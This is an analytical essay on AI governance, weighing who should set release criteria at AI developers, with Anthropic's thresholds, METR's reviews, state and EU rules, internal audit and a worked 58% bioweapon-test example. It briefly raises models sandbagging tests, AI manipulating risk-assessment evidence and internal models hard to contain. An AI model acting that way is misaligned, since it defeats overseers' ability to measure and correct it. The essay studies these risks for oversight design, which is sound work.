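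Anthropic reworded this threshold twice between February and July 2026. In April it explained that AI progress had to double, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it excluded cases where progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools have made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. For example, suppose progress would have slowed from a factor of nine a year to a factor of three without AI tools, but stays at nine with them. The tools have doubled the pace, because each year brings progress that would otherwise take two (3 × 3 = 9), but the threshold is not met because progress is no faster than before.

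Anthropic argued that the threshold should detect the start of runaway acceleration, and that a steady trend might simply continue. This argument addresses the threshold's purpose, as the FDA expects when a drug company changes a limit. The difficulty is that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who propose changes under the policy for the board to approve, also approved a Risk Report five weeks after the July change. The report concluded that the company's models had not crossed the threshold.

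### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, checking the reasoning as well as compliance. In its February report, the company argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this claim and relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) then published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to change the public report. METR could not reject the report, but its criticism led to a correction.

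In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed part of the August report from the internal text alone (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The arrangement was still a poor model, because readers would never have heard of a vetoed review.

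A larger study followed on 5 November. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. They saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 staff. This time METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. Scores on it were rising 1.9 times as fast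 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the study as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The threshold is a doubling, so an estimate of 1.9 with that interval cannot settle whether Anthropic had crossed it, and somebody has to judge. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and did not claim to have observed a doubling in its current models.

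METR may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic was already working on its own analysis. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, had promised it the day METR published its study, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster.

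The defence is partly reasonable, because publishing a method for accelerating AI research would spread the risk that METR was measuring. But it doesn't justify letting only the company and reviewers it gave access to read all the evidence. A regulator with its own right to the data could check it without publishing it, as the FDA does with confidential drug applications.

METR's reviews also came late. It judged the models of 15 July on 5 November, 113 days later. If Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, it made as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in more than seven months.

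Anthropic's current policy deals with some of these problems. It requires a full external review when a Risk Report has significant redactions and covers a model over the automated research threshold. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, the Trust must approve the choice of reviewer, and reviewers may publish anything except confidential information. They get the report within a week of the board receiving it and should comment within 30 days, so they may finish after the chief executive has approved it. The Trust can also request a review at any time, although it had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

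Without outside reviewers, an AI developer often judges its own work. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) recorded that the company had met one of its safety goals almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set the goal, designed the comparison and decided that it had succeeded. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section in which Claude reviews the assessment of the risk from Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that once AI systems do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, they might have manipulated the evidence.

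### Doubts among staff

By early October 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. One resignation is limited evidence about how a company decides on releases, but Robinson could see evidence that outsiders cannot and was unusually well placed to compare the reports with the tests behind them.

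Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, others wanted training to stop, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

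Anthropic's reply points to a gap in release authority, since a group that can only block public releases has no control over internal use. An aircraft can't hurt passengers before it leaves the factory, but an AI developer's staff may use a new model with access to the company's computers for months before any customer does. Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis for some internal models within 30 days of deciding that they pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, which can be well after staff have started using them. Anthropic's August report describes a separate review before internal deployment, and OpenAI's Critical threshold applies during development.

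Anthropic's formal reporting procedure covers possible noncompliance with its policy. If everyone has followed the policy but an employee doubts that a model is safe because a threshold is too high, the requirement is inadequate and there is no breach to report. The employee can still criticise a draft Risk Report, and the board will receive that criticism with the final version. Anthropic also promises not to use employment agreements to stop staff raising safety concerns in public. But neither route gives anyone outside the leadership the power to change the threshold.

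### State laws and the European code

American states have begun to regulate safety frameworks, mostly without specifying what should be in them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and publish their reasons for any material change. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will apply to developers of the most capable models with annual revenue above $500 million. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists the main duties as publishing a framework and reporting critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

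Under both laws the developer still chooses its own capability thresholds, so a company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less in it. Anthropic and OpenAI now each document their legal commitments separately from their wider ones. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers California's law and the European code, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current law. Calvin calls Anthropic's compliance documents weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and complains that nothing in them binds the company on internal deployment. Amodei defended this too as a matter of flexibility. A state can enforce only the commitments that the law covers.

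Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Like the other two laws, it builds on frameworks that the developers write, so its auditors will probably compare practice with each company's own promises. They should find safeguards that a company promised but did not switch on, but they would probably pass a threshold that is too high.

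The European Union asks for more separation of duties. A developer can sign the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing how the company manages severe risks, owning those risks, supporting and monitoring the work of managing them, and giving assurance that this work is adequate. The chapter assigns assurance to the board or another suitably independent body. This is fairly close to Criterion I of the American nuclear rules, which separates attaining quality from assuring it.

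Signatories also have to define and justify criteria for acceptable risk, and hold back a model that does not meet them. With some exceptions, they also need independent outside evaluators. The developer still proposes the limit, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). The Commission can therefore dispute a developer's criteria as well as its compliance with them. It is not yet known how willing the Commission will be to dispute the criteria when a model meets them.

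### Compliance reviews by third parties

Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed that independent reviewers check whether developers follow their own frameworks. They expected these reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. They listed drawbacks including expense, the chance of embarrassing findings and the risk of leaking sensitive information. They suggested minimal and more thorough versions for companies to choose from.

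About once a year, Anthropic will commission a third party to assess whether it kept the main procedural commitments in its policy. The review will not cover "substantive outcomes". It would be an audit-only function in nearly the strictest sense.

Anthropic's August Risk Report contains a good argument for having someone check that safeguards work. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. It had not noticed the gap earlier, and had to revise its past assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. The fault could be found without questioning any threshold, by checking that a safeguard the company already relied on was working. A reviewer who only read the paperwork could have missed it, as an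 auditor at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant might have missed the acid under the insulation.

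## Whether AI safety teams should set release criteria

AI developers write their own release criteria, and they also employ safety researchers, who test models for dangerous abilities and develop safeguards. The argument for letting the safety team set the criteria as well goes roughly as follows:

1. No outside body yet sets detailed technical limits for AI models, so somebody inside the company has to.
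2. Whoever writes the limits decides what an audit can find.
3. Safety researchers know the hazards best.
4. Therefore safety researchers should write the limits.

Developers still set the limits, even under the new state laws and the European code. Amodei wants this to change. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June 2026 he proposed that outside parties test the most capable models and that a government agency be able to block dangerous ones, much as the FAA does with aircraft. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that on 30 November he also called for mandatory safety thresholds, which companies would have to meet before going further. Even under such a law, company staff would probably draft many of the limits, much as Boeing's own engineers rated how serious an MCAS failure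 would be.

The claim about audits holds when auditors only compare practice with the company's own rules. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it had a model needing the third. When it applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy had broad capability thresholds for the fourth but lacked the detailed warning signs it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Exclusive: Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. An auditor using the May 2025 policy would have found no broken promise, because the company had already removed the promise. An auditor who may also ask whether a limit makes sense, as the workers at the Cooper nuclear plant did with their valve, depends much less on whoever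 wrote the limit.

Safety researchers seem to know most about the hazards. The FDA did not expect quality staff in a drug factory to know as much as the company's scientists, but AI safety researchers are scientists who often design the tests. Still, the staff who train a model may know better how to get the best performance from it, and many experts on biological weapons work elsewhere. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

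Expertise does not settle how much risk is acceptable. A virologist might estimate that a model doubles the yearly chance of a successful attack, from one in 100,000 to one in 50,000. The virologist has no special authority to decide whether the public should bear that extra risk in return for a useful product. Safety researchers' knowledge of the hazards is therefore a good reason for them to draft the limits, but a weaker reason for them to have the final word.

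### Four objections

A team that sets a limit, runs the test and reports the result is reviewing its own work. It may defend a limit that is too strict as readily as one that is too loose. Other industries have had this conflict of interest, and the clearest example is a NASA official who ended up reviewing his own work. The evidence from those industries does not show how much harm the conflict does.

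Setting release criteria would also expose the safety team to commercial pressure, just as the launch schedule put pressure on the Shuttle managers who could excuse the foam loss. If a safety team owns the limits, a product group that wants one loosened has to persuade only the head of safety, whose budget the chief executive probably sets. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has put off the first main stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as intended). A chief executive can defend such an expensive delay to investors and staff much more easily than a head of safety can. An AI safety team would also benefit from the Columbia investigators' remedy of separate funding and no responsibility for schedule.

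If safety teams set release criteria, product staff might stop thinking of safety as their job. Some utilities that built nuclear plants tacitly left quality to the quality department, although the evidence does not show that this caused their failures. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, an essay about developing AI in cautious steps, argues that everyone with power in the company, including leading engineers, must treat being ready to stop as one of their main jobs. Sharing responsibility matters for AI because much of the danger arises in training. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic is revising its training data and the simulated tasks on which its models practise. A safety team can't do that alone. Engineers who think the criteria are only the safety team's concern may train the model to meet them without making it safer.

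The last objection is that the team is too small to set release criteria as well as test models against them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure from the research group Epoch AI that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. That is about 79 working days, so a team of ten has 790 person-days per release. Suppose it needs 150 to revise the limits, 500 to run the tests and 300 to check the results and safeguards. It would be 160 person-days short, and would probably skimp on the limits or the checks because the release is waiting for the tests. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News, which suggests that a company can fix the shortage if it chooses to. But some nuclear utilities refused to pay for a few more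 inspectors, so an AI company may also be unwilling to add staff.

Three of these objections are much weaker if the team approves limits that someone else drafts. Approval takes less time, leaves the product group responsible for its proposal, and means the team is not the only judge of its own idea. The objection about commercial pressure remains, because the product group still needs the team's signature.

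### A model that solves 58% of the tasks

Suppose a company has a test of 100 tasks involved in making a biological weapon. It decides in advance that a model solving more than 50% of them needs stronger safeguards, which take six weeks to build. The safety team chose 50% because biology graduates with internet access solved 50 of the tasks. A new model solves 58. This is probably not luck, since a model with a true rate of 50% would score 58 or more only about 7% of the time.

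The product group argues that the test overstates the danger. Twenty of the tasks ask for facts found in any textbook, and the model solved 18 of them. It solved 40 of the other 80, which is 50%, and the rule applies only above 50%.

The graduates also did well on the textbook tasks, solving 16 of the 20, but they solved only 34 of the other 80. The equivalent limit on the shorter test is therefore 42.5%, and the model is still well above it. The product group has made the test harder without lowering the limit to match.

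If the safety team is only allowed to report, it tells the executives about the 58% and the graduates' scores, and recommends the safeguards. The executives may agree, or they may adopt the shorter test, keep the 50% limit and release the model the same day. An auditor who arrives a month later would find a documented test, an authorised change and a model that passed. The team's report would still be on file, and a board member or regulator who read it could ask about the graduates.

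If the safety team has the authority to hold a release, the model stays unreleased while its safeguards are missing. The product group would then ask whoever is responsible for the limit to accept the shorter test. If that person or group agrees, the model passes, and a team that may act only on a breach must allow the release. A team that may also act on a safety concern, like the inspectors at the proposed Fermi 3 reactor, can keep holding the model. But it then has to defend its judgment against an official pass, perhaps for six weeks, while competitors release their models.

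If the team must approve any change of limit, the product group has to put its proposal and evidence in writing. A competent reviewer would ask where the 50% came from and trace it to the graduates. The team could then approve the shorter test with a limit of 42.5%. This is better than rejecting the proposal, because the textbook tasks did add little to the test. Until the change takes effect, the 58% counts against the old limit, just as the weak batch of tablets did in the drug factory. The team also needs the power to hold the release, or managers could release the model during the review.

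If the safety team controls the limit, it can settle the matter in an afternoon, which is the quickest way to reach the right answer here. But suppose the product group had instead found that the team's answer key was wrong for 20 tasks, and that the model had really solved 45. The people who wrote the key would decide whether to admit the mistake, and nobody else could force them to. And if the chief executive persuaded the head of safety to accept the shorter test with the old limit, nobody else would have to approve the decision.

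Approval with a hold works best in this example, partly because the company recorded its reason for the limit. Without the graduates' scores, the 50% limit would have been arbitrary, and a reviewer would have had few arguments against the product group.

### The Three Lines Model

Companies in other industries, especially finance, often use the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model to divide risk management and oversight. Schuett (2023) describes the model in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. The first line is the staff who provide the product and are ultimately responsible for managing its risks. The second line is specialists in areas such as compliance or cybersecurity, who help the first line but also monitor and challenge it. The third line is internal audit, which stays out of operations and reports to the board of directors. Outside auditors and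 regulators are even more independent.

In the 58% example, the product group is the first line and the safety team is the second. Internal audit would examine how the company set its limit and handled the dispute. Under the three lines model, it is unclear whether the second line may veto a limit, since "challenge" could mean anything from emailing an objection to refusing approval. Safety researchers do first-line work when they build safeguards into the product, so the boundary between the lines is not always clear. Internal audit shouldn't write the criteria, because it would then have to assess its own work for the board.

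Schuett's internal audit has a wider task than an audit-only function because it also assesses whether the company's way of managing risk is adequate and effective. Its staff could ask why the limit was 50% as well as whether the model exceeded it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked down the AI company G42 for the narrower approach, giving it 25% for internal audit. G42 had promised independent yearly audits, but only to verify compliance with its own policy, and the reviewers noted that these might not examine whether the company had identified its risks properly.

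### The case for internal audit at AI developers

Schuett's argument is largely about what the board knows. Most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer reports how large the risks are. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report, for instance by pointing out flaws in its method.

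Internal auditors would have plenty to examine at an AI developer. The company may not have tested for some abilities, and laboratory results may not predict what happens in use. The people who build a model often test it too, and have reasons to play down a worrying result. Auditors could attend discussions of the scores and question convenient interpretations, such as the one about the 20 textbook tasks. They could also receive complaints from employees who fear retaliation, although Schuett concedes that this is not typically their role.

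Schuett names three limits of internal audit. It causes friction and may delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors might have found flaws that added weeks or months. Senior managers can also gain control of the audit team through informal influence, even if it formally reports to the board. Finally, the value of internal audit depends on the auditors, few of whom know both AI and auditing.

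There is also little direct evidence that internal audit would work at AI developers. The studies Schuett cites link it to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but they cover ordinary companies, and the best-run companies may also be the most likely to have good auditors. Schuett knew of no AI developer with an internal audit function at the time, so there were no results from AI companies. Davis-Besse offers some indirect support, because auditors who report to the board can tell it about faults that managers leave uncorrected.

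Better information does not always give a board control. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information from them. He returned, and directors had to resign. Schuett cautions that it is hard to know whether internal audit would have changed anything. The directors seem to have failed less because they lacked information than because staff did not support them once they acted on it.

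### How to build an internal audit function

Gomez and colleagues describe how internal audit could work at an AI developer. They distinguish audits of the model, the systems around it, and the company's decisions. In the 58% example, each type of audit would address a different question.

| What the audit covers | A question about the 58% | How fast findings go out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
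| The model | Would it solve more tasks with better prompts or tools? | Fast | High |
| Surrounding systems | Do the safeguards block these requests in real use? | Moderately fast | Medium |
| Governance | Who agreed to drop 20 tasks, and on what evidence? | Slowly | Low |

The ratings come from Gomez and colleagues, and the questions are invented. Governance audits are the cheapest and the most likely to catch the product group's mistake, but on their own they can miss failures in the technology. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit agency that had risk registers and an incident-handling policy but had not fixed weaknesses it knew about before its large data breach in 2017.

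They favour a head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The company's own auditors can then handle its most sensitive data, while the specialists add expertise and credibility. The mix of in-house and outside auditors can change over time. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018 and did most of it in-house by 2024. Auditors recruited from the company's safety team need to wait before auditing controls they recently helped design.

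Other industries usually audit high-risk areas once a year. An AI developer that releases a major model every 110 days would release about three between audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest adding quick reviews, but these take six to eight weeks, or 40 to 50% of the time between releases. They also suggest automated monitoring for systems such as access controls.

Access determines what an auditor can conclude. An auditor who sees only policies could confirm that the company had a 50% rule. Documents describing the test would reveal the 20 disputed tasks, and interviews might reveal who wanted to remove them. To check the 58% figure, the auditor would need the test results or the model. Companies can limit the security risk of giving access. For example, OpenAI gave the evaluator Apollo Research rate-limited access to the internal reasoning of two models for a fixed time.

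Gomez and colleagues also use the Boeing 737 MAX to show why auditors must see how people actually work. They write that audits found staff systematically failing to follow documented procedures, and that this contributed to fatal accidents. That description fits the door plug blowout, but nobody died in it. The fatal crashes stemmed from a wrong assumption about pilots, which nobody could have found by watching the factory floor. An auditor could have helped by asking how Boeing had tested that assumption, so the case supports audits that question the criteria.

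### Whether safety engineering is a good model for AI

Some AI safety researchers doubt that AI developers can learn much from nuclear plants and aircraft, partly because AI criteria are immature. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares the developers' commitments to a first version of a product, released early so that the company can improve it. Research alone could take decades to produce mature standards. Karnofsky therefore suggests judging companies less on the rigour of their criteria than on how often they revise them and whether they resolve the open questions they list.

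If this is right, auditing compliance with the criteria is less valuable, because everyone expects the criteria to be wrong. An elaborate approval process could also delay improvements. But each revision is a chance to loosen a limit when a model is about to exceed it. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change its policy at any time, so outsiders have to rely on trust. Requiring a second signature on each change addresses this problem and takes a few days. Frequent revision therefore seems to be a reason to keep approval quick rather than to remove it.

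The other reason is that an AI system may work against the people testing it. Unlike a weld being X-rayed, a capable model might recognise a test and fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If the model in the example deliberately failed 10 of the 58 tasks it could solve, it would score 48% and need no extra safeguards. Hostile users would also look for ways around any safeguards it had. On this view, AI safety is more like protecting an organisation against disloyal employees than like building aircraft.

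*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, by a physicist who moved from an engineering firm to AI safety research, concedes that an AGI can't be specified the way a sensor can. Engineers know what a sensor must measure and how accurately. Nobody could have given Jeff Bezos a specification in 1994 for everything Amazon would later do, and nobody could write one for an AI that founds and runs companies. However, an AI powerful enough to take control has to behave well the first time it gets the chance. The paper therefore argues that the engineers' methods, such as understanding the system deeply and running tests that might contradict that understanding, are the bare minimum, although the physicist admits to not knowing how to apply them.

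Readers of that essay offered more modest uses. One suggested aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate against particular kinds of hack. The physicist answered that a car tested on a warm, dry indoor track may fail in cold rain. Another reader, drawing on the accident researcher Nancy Leveson, proposed specifying the outcomes to avoid instead of everything the system should do. Release criteria mostly do this. The 50% limit describes one dangerous ability rather than good behaviour in general, so the difficulty of writing a full specification is a weaker objection to it, but the problem of sandbagging still applies in full.

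In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety-assurance researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) defend the engineering methods. They think AI developers have borrowed the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, without the practices behind it. Engineers develop the argument from the start of design until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written theirs for release, arguing that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of careful decisions throughout its development, not because it passed its tests. A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision the company has already made.

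Their reply deals better with immaturity than with sandbagging. They acknowledge that engineers have historically kept safety cases separate from security cases, which have to consider an attacker. For release criteria, though, their argument implies that the limits should apply from the start of training, when the company can still change what the model learns, and that a safety team joining at release can do little except object.

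The comparison with other industries is also more useful for understanding the organisation than the technology. Nothing about AI makes its developers less prone to schedule pressure or to defending their own rules. Both problems are more dangerous when the model is adversarial, because a release limit is then more likely to be wrong without anyone noticing.

### Ways to divide the work

A developer could have two safety groups, one that writes the limits and tests and another that tries to prove them wrong, for instance by getting the model to solve more than 58 tasks. The US Navy's submarine programme has a similar separation. So do companies that design computer chips or self-driving cars, according to a post by Yoav Hollander on the forum LessWrong. Their checking team is often larger than their design team, and a senior group that includes the chief executive reviews its evidence and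 decides whether to release the product, wait or release a reduced version. Schuett notes that Anthropic has a team that works to show how its alignment methods could fail. Two groups need twice as many scarce specialists, so a small developer might have to find the second group outside the company.

A cheaper option is joint approval, in which the product group or the safety researchers draft a limit and it takes effect only when the other side signs. Joint approval worked badly for designs at the South Texas nuclear project, but AI developers have far fewer limits to agree on. Anthropic's policy, for example, has only four capability thresholds. The company should still record who drafted each limit, so that someone is accountable for it.

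When the two sides disagree, or the product group wants to release a model that exceeds the limit, somebody above the project has to decide. The decision needs written reasons, as in NASA's procedure, and an expiry date. In the example, the product group might ask to give the model to 200 vetted laboratories for six weeks while engineers build the safeguards. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. A committee like that could hear such requests, but its members are not involved in the company's daily work, so they would need information from someone other than the people making the request. Internal audit could provide it.

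None of this removes the company's interest in releasing its own model, so it also needs outside evaluators. CNA reports that six METR employees now have desks at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's consent, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Unlike a bank, however, Anthropic chooses who examines it. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs comments that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they will spend most of their time keeping up with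 the documents.

Outside auditors also need standards to audit against. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that they use confidential information to verify developers' claims and evaluate their practices against relevant standards. It acknowledges that standards for how companies should work with outside assessors are only beginning to appear, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks who would decide whether a developer's risk report is good enough, and doubts that a law could specify a report that companies could not game. Until someone outside the company can reject its limits, an outside audit has the same weakness as an internal one.

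Amodei's latest proposals would give the authorities that power and time to use it. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version. Gomez and colleagues' quick audits would fit within 60 days but not 14, and METR's November judgment on Anthropic's July models would have come too late even for a 90-day wait.
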